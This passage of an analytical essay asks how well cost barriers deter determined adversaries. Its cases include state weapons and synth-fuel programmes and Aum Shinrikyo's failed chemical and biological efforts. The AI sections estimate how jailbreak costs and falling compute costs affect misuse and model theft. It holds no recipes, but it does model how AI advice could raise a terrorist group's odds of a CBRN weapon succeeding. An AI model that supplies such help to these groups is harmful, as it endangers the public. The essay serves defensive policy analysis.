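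Germany spent about 8 million marks (roughly $2 million) on nuclear research, a thousandth of what the Manhattan Project cost. Wellerstein considers Germany's failure to move from the laboratory to industrial production much more important than any scientific mistake. An effort on the American scale would have taken about 5 per cent of a year's German output, and its plants would have been within range of Allied bombers.

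The same government paid for the V-2, a ballistic missile that carried about a ton of explosive. In *The Rocket and the Reich* (1995), Michael Neufeld estimates that the army's rocket programme cost about $500 million, and judges that it burdened Germany about as heavily as the Manhattan Project did the United States. Germany fired about 3,000 V-2s, which together delivered less explosive than British bombers dropped on Dortmund in one day in March 1945. Neufeld points out that more people died making the missile than were killed by its attacks, and that most of those who died making it were concentration camp prisoners.

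Germany also had a cheaper missile, the V-1, a small pilotless aircraft with a slightly smaller warhead than the V-2's. A V-1 cost about 5,000 marks, while a V-2 cost between 50,000 and 100,000. Part of the extra cost bought an advantage, since fighters and guns could shoot down a V-1 but nothing could stop a V-2. But Germany could have fired at least ten V-1s for the price of each V-2.

German leaders refused the bomb because the physicists had no prototype, no delivery date and little wish to promise one, not because the leaders disliked waste. The rocket engineers had a working missile to show by October 1942, a large research centre already in operation and officers who lobbied for them.

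### Libya gives up

Libya's nuclear programme was one of the cheapest in this group. From the late 1990s Libya bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from the black-market network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Estimates of what it paid start at about $100 million, or 0.4 per cent of its 2003 output. That December, Muammar Gaddafi's government announced that it would give up the whole programme.

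Money for the programme can't have been the main reason. Sanctions had held back Libya's oil industry for years. In August 2003 Libya agreed to pay up to $2.7 billion to the families of those killed in the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, most of it tied to the lifting of sanctions. Libya was therefore willing to spend perhaps 20 times as much to end its isolation as it had spent on centrifuges.

Fear may also have mattered. Libya opened secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003, just before the two countries invaded Iraq, and in October they intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. *Who "Won" Libya?* (Jentleson and Whytock, 2005) gives more weight to years of diplomacy and sanctions than to the threat of force. The timing fits either explanation.

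Libya also had little to lose. It had ordered 10,000 centrifuges but had not enriched any uranium. Giving up a failing programme was much easier than giving up finished bombs would have been.

### Which explanations survive?

The table compares the cases. All shares are approximate and, unless otherwise noted, show total cost as a percentage of one year's national output.

| Programme | Cheaper alternative | Penalty | Share of output | Main reason | Result |
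|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, several enrichment methods | One method | $493 million | 0.2% | Fear of delay | Bomb in 1945 |
| Germany, fuel from coal | Imports | Several times the import price | 1.4% for ten plants | Preparation for war | Large output until 1944 |
| South Africa, fuel from coal | Imports and storage | About threefold in the 1960s | Up to 18% | Fear of a cut-off | About 30% of petrol |
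| South Africa, Z-plant | Buying on the market | Four to 19 times | 0.4% a year at the peak, for the whole corporation | Sanctions, then the operator's interests | Costly reactor fuel |
| North Korea, bomb | Possibly none | Lost exports | 2% a year | Survival of the regime | Working weapons |
| Germany, V-2 | V-1 | Ten to 20 times per missile | 1% | Revenge and army lobbying | Little military effect |
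| Germany, bomb (refused) | Conventional arms | Unknown | 5% if on the American scale | Too slow | Laboratory research |
| Libya, bomb (abandoned) | Doing without | Sanctions | 0.4% | Relief from isolation | No enriched uranium |

Neither the cost penalty nor the share of national output distinguishes the programmes that states paid for from those they refused. South Africa spent up to 18 per cent of a year's output on making fuel from coal, while Libya abandoned a programme that had cost it less than half of one per cent.

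Threats to a state's survival could explain several of the cases, but they make a government value protection more while giving it less time to wait for it. Germany was in much greater danger in 1942 than in 1936, yet it paid for synthetic fuel in 1936 and decided not to build an atomic bomb in 1942. The United States feared defeat less than Germany did and had no enemy bombers overhead, so it had time for a longer project.

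An embargo, or the expectation of one, is the best explanation for the fuel programmes. South Africa's repeated refusals are strong evidence for this, because the country and the technology stayed the same while the supply of oil became less secure. The comparison is less clear after 1973 because oil prices also rose. An embargo also tends to be a better explanation of which route a state takes than of whether it wants the result. It cannot explain why Libya stopped when black-market sellers were still willing to supply it.

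Governments that can command labour and capital can more easily keep funding uneconomic programmes. To sustain theirs, Nazi Germany conscripted companies and enslaved prisoners, and South Africa charged motorists. But this power doesn't determine which programmes a state will fund, since Speer had more of it than almost anyone and still refused to pursue an atomic bomb.

Prestige is harder to test, because leaders can claim it for almost any programme. It probably helped the V-2 programme, since Hitler saw the rocket as a weapon of revenge. It does not explain South Africa's bombs well, because the government kept them secret until 1993, after dismantling them. Making fuel from coal did not impress foreigners much either. Sparks quotes a European industrialist who told Rousseau in 1964 that owning coal was "an embarrassment, like having colonies".

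The interests of the agencies that run a programme seem to matter most once the programme exists. They help explain why the Z-plant stayed open and why Sasol kept its subsidy. These interests had less influence at the start. In 1960 Rousseau recommended the cheaper policy, although he found a profitable role for Sasol in managing it.

Scott Sagan's *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996) organises many of the same explanations into three models. In the security model, a state builds the bomb because a rival has it or otherwise threatens the state. In the domestic politics model, the bomb serves scientists, soldiers or politicians who want budgets or votes. Sagan's example is India, which waited ten years after China's first test in 1964 and then carried out its own when its government was unpopular. In the norms model, weapons express what leaders think a modern or great state should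 have, as with France under Charles de Gaulle.

Sagan warns that historians often start from a decision to build the bomb and then look for the threat that must have caused it. Almost every state faces some threat that would fit. The same warning applies to the reasons in the table, which come partly from people justifying their own actions.

The models have different implications for a defender who wants to make a state less willing to pay. If the state is seeking security, a treaty or an alliance might help. If an agency is protecting its budget, evidence that the programme is wasteful may have no effect, because the wasted money funds the agency. If leaders want a symbol, a high price may even add to the programme's appeal.

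The cases suggest that a state is most likely to pay for an uneconomic programme when it thinks it cannot safely buy what the programme would produce, expects the programme to deliver in time and can make people other than the decision-makers pay. It is even more likely to pay if the organisation can show early results. A state is more likely to refuse when the programme endangers something its leaders value more, as Libya's did. North Korea's leaders faced harsher sanctions and kept going, perhaps because they didn't trust any promise of safety that depended on giving up the bomb. In 2011, when NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Gaddafi, North Korea's foreign ministry cited Libya's disarmament as a mistake.

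### Paying without succeeding

A state willing to pay any price for a nuclear weapon may still fail to build one. Jacques Hymans, in *Botching the Bomb* (2012), counts seven countries that began dedicated nuclear weapons projects before 1970. All seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by the time he wrote, and they took about 17 years.

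Later nuclear projects were no faster, even though much of the science was public and equipment had improved. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Hymans blames management. Nuclear projects need thousands of skilled people to share bad news and correct each other's mistakes. Rulers who govern through personal loyalty and fear tend to promote favourites, demand impossible deadlines and punish failure, so their scientists hide problems or work on the wrong things. Projects do better when rulers leave the experts alone, even in poor countries such as China in the 1960s.

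Libya fits this account well. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Unclear Physics* (2016) that Gaddafi had weakened the Libyan state so much that it could not plan or supervise a complex project. It could buy centrifuges but lacked the people to assemble and run them. North Korea fits less well. Its government is highly personal and often brutal, and its first test, in 2006, produced less than a kiloton. Bad management may have delayed the programme, but North Korea kept trying and its later bombs worked.

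Export controls and inspections also became stricter after 1970, so management alone doesn't explain the slower pace. The countries that started later were also, on average, poorer and less industrialised. With only 17 projects to compare, these causes are hard to separate.

The problem occurs outside nuclear weapons too. Japan also tried to make fuel from coal before and during the Second World War. Stranges (2003), in *Synthetic Fuel Production in Prewar and World War II Japan*, calls the attempt a "case study in technological failure". Japan had much the same motive as Germany, but Germany had I.G. Farben and a decade of industrial experience.

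### The programmes nobody started

These cases overrepresent the programmes that governments approved, because those leave behind buildings, budgets and retired engineers who can describe the work. A programme that a minister rejects after a short meeting may leave a single memo or no record at all.

Missing records of refusals can make governments seem much more willing to pay for uneconomic programmes than they are. Suppose 100 governments consider such a programme, ten pay for it and 90 refuse. If historians learn of all ten programmes but only five of the refusals, it will look as if two-thirds of governments paid, when only a tenth did. The refusals they find will also be unusual, because a government that nearly agreed leaves more records than one that never took the idea seriously.

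The spread of nuclear weapons gives some idea of how common refusal is. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today, although many more could afford them. Singh and Way, in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004), studied about 150 countries, including those that never showed any interest in the bomb, and found that states with serious rivals were more likely to seek it. But such a study depends on what outsiders know, and would miss a programme that a government considered and dropped in secret.

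Most countries that never built nuclear weapons had no strong reason to want them, so their restraint is little guide to how a state with a strong motive would behave. States that had both the motive and the means but still declined are a better comparison, but few of them have open archives. South Africa's early refusals to back making fuel from coal are well documented largely because it later reversed them. Some of Anglovaal's rejected proposals from the 1930s and 1940s survive in the archive of Sasol, a company that would not exist if the government had kept refusing.

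## Do ideological groups pay costs that others refuse?

Only a few do. Members of violent ideological groups often give up their savings, families or lives, but the groups usually choose cheap, familiar weapons. The clearest exception is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. It spent tens of millions of dollars on weapons that probably killed fewer people than ordinary explosives would have.

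### What Aum Shinrikyo spent

Aum began in 1984 as a yoga school run by Chizuo Matsumoto, a partly blind acupuncturist who later called himself Shoko Asahara. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) interviewed former leaders, some of them on death row, for *Aum Shinrikyo*, the fullest account of the cult's weapons. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. History of War's *Aum Shinrikyo Cult/Terrorist Organisation* estimates its wealth at $300 million to $1 billion, and *Chemical/biological terrorism* estimates its assets at more than $1 billion.

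In 1990 Asahara and 24 followers stood for parliament. The campaign cost about $7 million, and Asahara won 1,783 of about 500,000 votes. He decided the public was not worth saving, and the cult turned to weapons that might bring on the apocalypse he had predicted.

The cult's largest known weapons expense was a sarin factory. The United Nations later estimated that the building and its contents cost $30 million. About 100 members worked on it, but Danzig and colleagues concluded that it never produced any sarin. A few people in a small laboratory made the sarin that the cult used.

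RAND puts well-resourced terrorist groups in OC3, the class with ten people and up to $1 million per operation. Aum's factory cost 30 times as much and employed ten times as many people. That spending would place the cult above OC4, the class for leading state-sponsored groups, but its skills would place it much lower, because OC4 assumes 100 specialists and Aum relied on ordinary members, many of whom probably didn't know what they were helping to make. The comparison is rough, since RAND's classes describe attempts to steal AI models and leave out the cost of facilities the attacker already has. Still, a defender who assumed that no terrorist group would spend more than $1 million would badly underestimate the richest ones.

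Aum could also easily afford the factory, which cost between 3 and 10 per cent of the cult's assets if those were worth between $300 million and $1 billion. South Africa committed a larger share of a year's national output to making fuel from coal.

### Five years of failure

Aum's first attempts were biological. Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's doctor, recalled that in 1990 the cult released what it believed was a deadly toxin 20 to 40 times. Nobody fell ill, and nobody outside the cult noticed. The cult tried a different agent in 1993 and failed again.

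The cult's chemical weapons did kill people, though many of those attacks also failed. In June 1994 Asahara sent followers to the city of Matsumoto to kill judges he expected to rule against the cult. The judges survived, but the sarin killed eight other people. That December the cult murdered a man with another nerve agent, and the Tokyo attack killed 13. About 6,250 people were counted as injured in Tokyo, mostly because they sought compensation, but Danzig and colleagues think only a few hundred suffered severe physical harm.

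Those 22 deaths took five years of work. In *Toxic Terror* (2000), Tucker judges that a conventional bombing would probably have killed more people than the Tokyo attack did. A month after that attack, a truck bomb built by two men killed 168 people in Oklahoma City.

Comparing the totals is slightly unfair to Aum's planners because, according to *Weapons of mass impact*, the cult intended to kill many thousands, far more than it did. It had also destroyed most of its chemical stocks in early 1995 because it feared a police raid, so it attacked Tokyo with a weaker, hurriedly made batch. Nakagawa believed that Aum would have achieved mass production within a few more years. He may have been right, but engineers often make such claims about projects that others stopped. Aum's programme, like Iraq's calutrons, ended before anyone could see what it would have achieved at full scale.

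Aum also probably did not knowingly accept high costs. Its leaders made their own equipment partly for secrecy and partly because they thought it would be faster and cheaper than buying it. They were wrong, and the equipment kept breaking down. They also did not choose their weapons by comparing what each could do. Most of the men in charge loved science fiction, and they discussed plasma guns and giant mirrors in space as well. Danzig and colleagues found no strategy behind the choices and compared the leaders to children who drop a toy for another when the first becomes difficult.

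Yet the cult kept trying, even after accidents poisoned its own members. It changed agents, redesigned its equipment and restarted work that it had abandoned after brushes with the police. A company that had wasted this much money would probably have closed the project, because its owners would have wanted a return. But Aum's members had given their property to a man they regarded as a saviour, and they were in no position to ask for it back.

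### What most violent groups use

Few groups have followed Aum's example. Ouvry, a French maker of protective clothing, examined 201,183 terrorist events over 49 years. Attackers used explosives in nearly half of them and firearms in 32 per cent. They used chemical weapons in 344 (0.17 per cent) and biological weapons in 36 (0.02 per cent). Ouvry sells protection against chemical and biological weapons, so it has no obvious reason to understate their use.

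Academic counts are of a similar size. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* identified 353 chemical incidents, which peaked at 32 in 2016 and fell to between three and five a year by 2020 and 2021. Other databases also include radiological and nuclear weapons, and plots that were never carried out. One of them, cited in *Breaking taboos*, lists 517 cases of groups pursuing such weapons between 1990 and 2017, and 224 of groups using them. Binder (2025) describes a newer database with 593 events between 1990 and 2024, or about 17 a year worldwide.

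Research on terrorist innovation helps explain these numbers. Bruce Hoffman, in *Inside Terrorism* (1998), describes terrorists as radical in their politics but conservative in their methods. Adam Dolnik, who compared Aum with three other groups in *Understanding Terrorist Innovation* (2007), found that most groups improve familiar weapons in small steps. A group that must impress supporters and replace lost members needs attacks that work, and a gun or bomb its members already know how to use is more reliable than a project that may produce nothing for years.

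These counts don't show how many groups are willing to pay for something more ambitious. A group that plants a bomb every week adds 52 events a year to a database, while one that spends five years on a single weapon may add one or none. Chemical attacks could therefore make up 0.17 per cent of events but a much larger share of what terrorists spend. The databases also miss plots that groups abandoned before anyone found out.

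Groups may also avoid these weapons because they cannot make them. START's *Global CBRN Data Suite and Portal* (2025), from a research consortium at the University of Maryland, concludes that violent groups generally lack significant chemical or biological skill. It describes sophisticated biological efforts as extremely uncommon and limited to crimes involving insiders. If lack of skill is the main reason, we can infer little from the record about what these groups would do if the skill became easy to get.

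The Center for Nonproliferation Studies recalls that after Aum Shinrikyo's Tokyo attack, many experts expected the group's "qualitative leap" to inspire others soon, while some did not. *The aftermath of Aum Shinrikyo* pointed out that the same events supported both views. Aum had broken a taboo, but it had also shown that a very rich group could get poor results and provoke the full force of the state. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several senior figures predicted a mass-casualty WMD attack within five or ten years, but none came. Islamic State later made and used chemical weapons in Iraq and Syria, where it controlled whole cities, but it killed far more people with guns and bombs.

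### Al-Qaeda's cheaper choice

Al-Qaeda is a good test because it had money, a wish to kill thousands and members who were willing to die. The 9/11 Commission Report (2004) cites a CIA estimate that al-Qaeda spent about $30 million a year before the September 2001 attacks, as much as Aum's entire factory cost. When an interviewer asked Osama bin Laden about chemical and nuclear weapons in December 1998, he said that acquiring weapons to defend Muslims was a religious duty.

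His organisation spent little on that duty. In the early 1990s its agents tried to buy uranium in Sudan for $1.5 million, but the material was apparently fake. In 1999 it started a chemical and biological programme with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, according to files that *Wall Street Journal* reporters found on a computer in Kabul. It later recruited Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with a biology degree from an American university, who spent several months in a laboratory near Kandahar without producing a usable weapon. The American invasion of Afghanistan in late 2001 ended the work.

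In one of the files, Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's deputy, wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed these weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. But after his own failures, Asahara decided that the American warnings were a trick to make terrorists waste their time.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people and cost al-Qaeda between $400,000 and $500,000, less than 2 per cent of its annual spending. The plot would have fitted within the budget RAND sets for an OC3 operation. The 19 hijackers carried knives and used the aircraft they seized as weapons. They didn't need expensive technology because they were willing to die.

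Al-Qaeda might have spent more on unconventional weapons if it had kept its base in Afghanistan, since its biological work had barely started. But when it had to choose where to put its money and best people, it chose the method more likely to work.

### Goals that are not for sale

Psychologists have studied sacred values as one reason why cost might not influence such groups. A sacred value is something, such as a holy site or a right to return to lost land, that a person refuses to trade for money or any other material benefit. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested what happens when someone offers such a trade. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad.

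Everyone in the experiments opposed the compromises, but only some would reject them however great the benefit to their people. These "moral absolutists" made up 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and roughly 80 per cent of the refugees. Each participant then read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. The first contained only the compromise, the second added a material benefit, and the third added a symbolic concession by the other side. Each survey included two experiments, and the table shows one from each survey.

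| Group | Compromise | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | $1 billion a year from the US for 100 years | Palestinians give up their right of return |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up their right of return | $1 billion a year from the US and EU for 100 years | Israel gives up its claimed sacred right to the West Bank |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | $1,000 a year from Israel to each family for ten years | Israel gives up its claimed sacred right to the West Bank |

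The material benefit made participants who were not absolutists less hostile to the deal, as an economist would expect, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. The symbolic concession made absolutists less angry and less supportive of violent opposition, even though they did not think it made the deal more likely to succeed. The concession roughly halved the odds that students would express intense anger and disgust, and the odds that refugees would report joy on hearing of a suicide attack. Among settlers, strong support for a violent response fell to about a quarter of its previous level.

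In some of the experiments the added benefit was a life free of war and violence, and absolutists reacted the same way as they did to money. This weakens the objection that the offers of money were insultingly small, though a billion dollars a year came to only about $140 for each Israeli. A better objection is that the deals were imaginary, so respondents lost nothing by refusing them. People may say they would never accept a payment and then accept it. Ginges and Atran note that usually only a small part of a population goes on to commit violence for a sacred cause.

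Atran reports similar reactions in other countries. In an article quoted in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), he describes interviews, surveys and experiments that also included Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. Material offers backfired there too, even over Iran's right to a nuclear capability, which did not start as a religious issue.

These results are good evidence that some people will not sell their goals, but much weaker evidence that such people will use wasteful methods, because no one in the experiments had to choose between a cheap and an expensive way to reach the same goal. In the attacker's calculation, p × V > C, a sacred goal makes V so large that C hardly matters to the decision to act, but it doesn't make a bad method any better.

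A devoted group may even have more reason to be efficient. Suppose it can spend $1 million on either one attempt with a 30 per cent chance of success or ten independent attempts at $100,000 each, with a 20 per cent chance apiece. A group that cares only about success will choose the ten attempts, which give it an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A group will choose the single expensive attempt only if the cheaper ones cannot achieve what it wants, if it misjudges the odds or if it values the weapon for its own sake. Aum's leaders misjudged the odds badly and were fascinated by the weapons.

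### Sacrifice as a test of loyalty

The second mechanism comes from the economics of religion. In *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992), the economist Laurence Iannaccone argued that strict religious groups survive because their demands keep out people who would enjoy the benefits of membership without contributing. If joining requires a sacrifice that people value at $5,000 a year, someone who values membership at $8,000 will join, but someone who values it at $3,000 will not. The group is smaller, but each member can rely more on the others. Rules about dress, diet and friendships with outsiders also make life outside the group less attractive, so members put more of their time into the group.

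Historical evidence supports the idea that ideological groups accept sacrifices others refuse. Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler (2003) studied 83 American communes, most of them from the nineteenth century, and found that religious communes tended to last longer if their rules demanded more sacrifice. They found no such effect in secular communes, so sacrifice may help a group last only when members share a belief that gives it meaning.

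Eli Berman applied the theory to violence in *Radical, Religious, and Violent* (2009). A terrorist group is in danger if even one member sells its plans to the police. A group that has tested its members' loyalty through years of sacrifice can attempt operations that would be too risky for others. Berman and David Laitin (2008) argue that this helps explain why groups such as Hamas and Hezbollah, which also run schools and clinics for their communities, have been unusually deadly.

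Aum required members who renounced the world to hand over their possessions and break with their families. Danzig and colleagues report that the number of these members rose from three at the end of 1986 to 390 at the end of 1989. The leaders also committed murders together, which tied them to one another and made it dangerous to leave.

In Iannaccone's theory, however, members make sacrifices because these help the group function, and wasting $30 million on a factory does not screen anyone. Aum did impose plenty of hard and pointless labour, which is arguably a test of devotion. But this is unlikely to explain why its leaders kept paying, because they wanted the weapons to work and were disappointed when they did not.

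Costly commitment may instead make a group technically inefficient even if its members don't want that, because tests of loyalty don't select for technical skill. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a skill the group needs. If the group trusts only 390 people, and they are a random sample, the chance that at least one of them has the skill is 32 per cent. A government that can advertise the job to a million people can expect about 1,000 of them to have it. Aum did better than a random sample because it recruited at universities, but its trusted circle was still tiny. Bleek estimates that roughly a dozen people personally carried out its crimes.

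Danzig and colleagues found this problem throughout Aum's programme. Asahara put a man with the wrong scientific training in charge of the biological work and kept him there through repeated failure, largely because the man held a high religious rank. The most capable chemist had a low rank, and his superiors made him use a method he knew was worse. Danzig and colleagues conclude that a shortage of skill limited the programme more than any lack of demand for weapons did. Most of the efficiency penalty therefore came from how the cult was organised, and its leaders may never have known how large that penalty was.

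### What AI help changes

AI help could matter a great deal to a group like Aum, because it already had money and commitment. The cult could easily have paid for a jailbreak, since its factory cost 1,000 times the $30,000 limit that Clymer and colleagues' safety case sets for novices.

AI's most important effect may be to ease the conflict between secrecy and skill. Aum could not consult outside experts without risking exposure, so it relied on people it trusted. A group that runs a model on its own computers can get advice without involving anyone who might report it to the police. The model might also provide a second opinion. Aum's leaders argued for years about why their biological attacks had failed, and nobody in their circle had both the knowledge and the independence to settle the question.

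It is less clear how far written advice can replace practical experience. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig saying that biology requires "a hands-on feel" that people get only in a laboratory. Bleek also thinks Aum's biological programme faced so many separate obstacles that solving one would have left it stuck at the next.

But even partial help from AI could make a large difference to such a programme. Suppose it has to get through five independent stages, with a 30 per cent chance at each. It will succeed about once in 400 tries. If AI doubles the chance at only three of the stages, it will succeed about once in 50 tries. A group that gives up after its first failure would still have only a 2 per cent chance of success, but for one that is as persistent as Aum and tries ten times, the chance would rise from about 2 per cent to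 18 per cent.

Better advice might also lead a group away from unconventional weapons. Al-Qaeda did not need a chemist to kill nearly 3,000 people, and a competent adviser could have told Asahara that his programme was a poor use of money. He might not have listened. In 1993 one of his followers warned that a truck they were preparing for an attack would catch fire, but the follower's superior ignored him and the truck caught fire.

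## What does cost still buy against an adversary who will pay?

Raising the cost of an attack mostly delays an adversary who will pay, and the delay is shorter than a large cost multiple suggests. High costs can also limit how many targets the adversary attacks, make its work easier to notice, and tie up money and people it wanted for something else. The value of these benefits depends on what the adversary is after.

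### How long a penalty lasts

Suppose the cost of reproducing a capability by the best route falls by a factor of g each year, and an adversary's only route costs k times as much. With a fixed budget, the adversary has to wait until progress has cancelled the penalty. That takes t years, where gᵗ = k, so

t = ln k / ln g

If costs fall threefold a year, a tenfold penalty delays the adversary by 2.1 years and a hundredfold penalty by 4.2. If they fall sixfold a year, the delays are 1.3 and 2.6 years.

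An adversary who can afford the penalty of a more expensive route doesn't have to wait for costs to fall. Suppose a capability costs $100 million by the best route and $1 billion by the only route open to a state. The state can pay $1 billion now or, if costs fall threefold a year, wait 2.1 years and pay $100 million. It will pay now if it values having the capability 2.1 years sooner at more than $900 million. The penalty can still delay a state this rich if the more expensive route requires more of something that money cannot quickly buy, such as the output of China's chip factories.

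Nobody knows g precisely. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put the scores of 179 models on 38 standard tests onto a single scale of capability. They used three families of Llama models, each trained by one recipe at several sizes, to estimate how much capability extra computing power adds, and attributed the rest of the improvement over time to better algorithms and data. Their central estimate is that the computing power needed for a fixed capability fell about sixfold a year, but estimates across the three families ranged from no fall to a 50-fold fall.

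Other recent estimates differ just as much. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates to get about 2.5-fold a year, giving most weight to the cost of running models rather than training them. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who also led the study of benchmarks, guesses about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that it is between twofold and 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on how one averages the data.

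| Annual fall in cost | Delay from a tenfold penalty | Delay from a hundredfold penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |
| 16-fold | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that the highest figures depend on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of computing power. Later developers could match such a model cheaply because it had been wasteful. The objection seems right, but defenders should still care about the high figures. If a wasteful model is the first to show a dangerous capability, the cost of that capability may fall very quickly in the following year.

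Small adversaries may have to wait longer than the formula implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured gain comes from a few innovations that help more as training runs get larger. According to Epoch AI's description of the paper's experiments, the modern transformer design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 30 times as many. These runs were tiny, so it is uncertain how far the pattern extends.

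The formula also leaves out changes that would shorten the delay, such as cheaper chips. If algorithms improve threefold a year and the price of computing power halves every two years, the dollar cost of a given level of performance falls 4.2-fold a year, and a tenfold cost penalty delays the adversary by 1.6 years instead of 2.1. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of running models at a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year, with algorithms contributing about threefold. The adversary's budget may also grow, or its penalty may shrink, as China's did when its chip yields improved. But an adversary that cannot learn the leaders' unpublished methods will wait longer.

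Progress may also be speeding up. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) reports an outside analysis that found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the pace of efficiency gains doubled everywhere, turning a threefold annual fall into a ninefold one, every delay in the table would halve.

Leading developers keep improving their models while an adversary catches up. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a leader would use 29 times as much after 2.1 years, with methods ten times as efficient. An adversary who had waited out a tenfold penalty would have matched the leader's old model but would face a new one trained with the equivalent of 290 times the computing power.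 *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) makes the same point about governments that want their own national models: a fixed level of capability soon becomes cheap, but it lags behind what their adversaries may have. This lag matters a great deal to a military or commercial rival, but much less to a group whose plan needed only the old model.

### A cost barrier that aged

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher the US government adopted in 1977, shows how a cost barrier can weaken over time. A DES key has 56 bits, so there are 2⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 72 million billion. That year, the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could try them all in about a day. Government experts disputed the estimate, but even at that price, hardly anyone except a large state would have paid for such a machine.

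Twenty years later, volunteers who pooled thousands of ordinary computers took 96 days to find a single DES key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine with about 1,800 custom chips for less than $250,000. It tested some 90 billion keys a second and found a key in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possible keys. Anyone with such a machine could also decrypt old messages they had saved, so DES had failed to protect secrets that had to last more than 21 years.

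Cryptographers could fix this by making keys longer. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost nothing to the user's. If the price of computing power halves every 18 months, each bit adds 18 months of protection. The standard that replaced DES has keys of at least 128 bits, and the 72 extra bits would add 108 years, provided nobody finds a shortcut.

AI developers have no comparable way to multiply an attacker's costs. The fortyfold increase that AISI measured in the effort needed for a jailbreak took skilled work by the developers, and it equals slightly more than five bits of cryptographic security.

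### Time to prepare

A delay helps the public only if somebody uses it to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this time an adaptation buffer. It runs from a capability's first appearance until many actors can afford it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged governments to treat such preparation as a complement to restrictions on AI itself.

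Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. A government can watch the most advanced systems by looking for the largest clusters, which keep getting bigger. But stopping novices from getting help with smallpox becomes harder every year, because that help requires less and less computing power. She would rather use the buffer to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and help power companies improve their defences. She would lengthen the buffer by modestly delaying open releases and by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier, so that preparation can start sooner.

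In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain why there is a buffer before dangerous capabilities spread. Greater efficiency has an access effect, which lets more people reach a given level of performance, and a performance effect, which lets everyone get more from the same budget. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of that. But the same improvements helped the biggest spenders build better models. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect large developers to encounter dangerous capabilities first, which lets them warn others and use their stronger models for defence.

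Pilz and colleagues' argument works best for software, where a stronger model might find and fix flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They accept that biotechnology may greatly favour attackers. A stronger model might design a vaccine quickly, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and persuade others to take it.

The buffer also seems short. In late 2025 AISI put the gap between closed and open models at four to eight months, and a more recent estimate is about four. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a developer that gives selected defenders a head start of τ years before releasing a model to everyone. The head start works only if the defenders finish deploying their protection before the public release and before adversaries find a substitute. If defenders finish at a constant rate of μ per year and adversaries succeed at a rate of λ, the chance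 of this is

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey's baseline value for λ is 0.95, so sophisticated adversaries need 1.05 years on average. Suppose defenders need six months on average, so μ = 2. A four-month head start then works 42 per cent of the time, and a full year works 64 per cent. If defenders needed only three months on average, the four-month head start would work 65 per cent of the time. In this example, halving the defenders' time helps about as much as eight more months of secrecy, and is probably easier to arrange.

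### Fewer attacks

RAND estimates that the leading states can each run over 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. A defender who can stop OC4 attacks therefore forces such a state to choose which targets get its few OC5 operations.

Suppose a state can mount either 100 OC4 operations a year or five at OC5, and that 20 companies hold secrets it wants. Each operation has an independent 30 per cent chance of success against defences that fall just short of stopping it. If OC4 operations are good enough, the state can attack each company five times and expect to steal secrets from about 17 of them. If it needs OC5 operations, it can make only five attempts across all 20 companies and expect one or two successes.

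This is an excellent result if the 20 secrets are all different. It is much less good if they are similar AI models and the state needs only one, because five attempts still give it an 83 per cent chance of at least one success. The state could also use all five attempts on the company it most wants to steal from, which would then be no safer than before. Limiting the number of attempts protects lower-priority targets, which probably don't include the developer of the world's best model.

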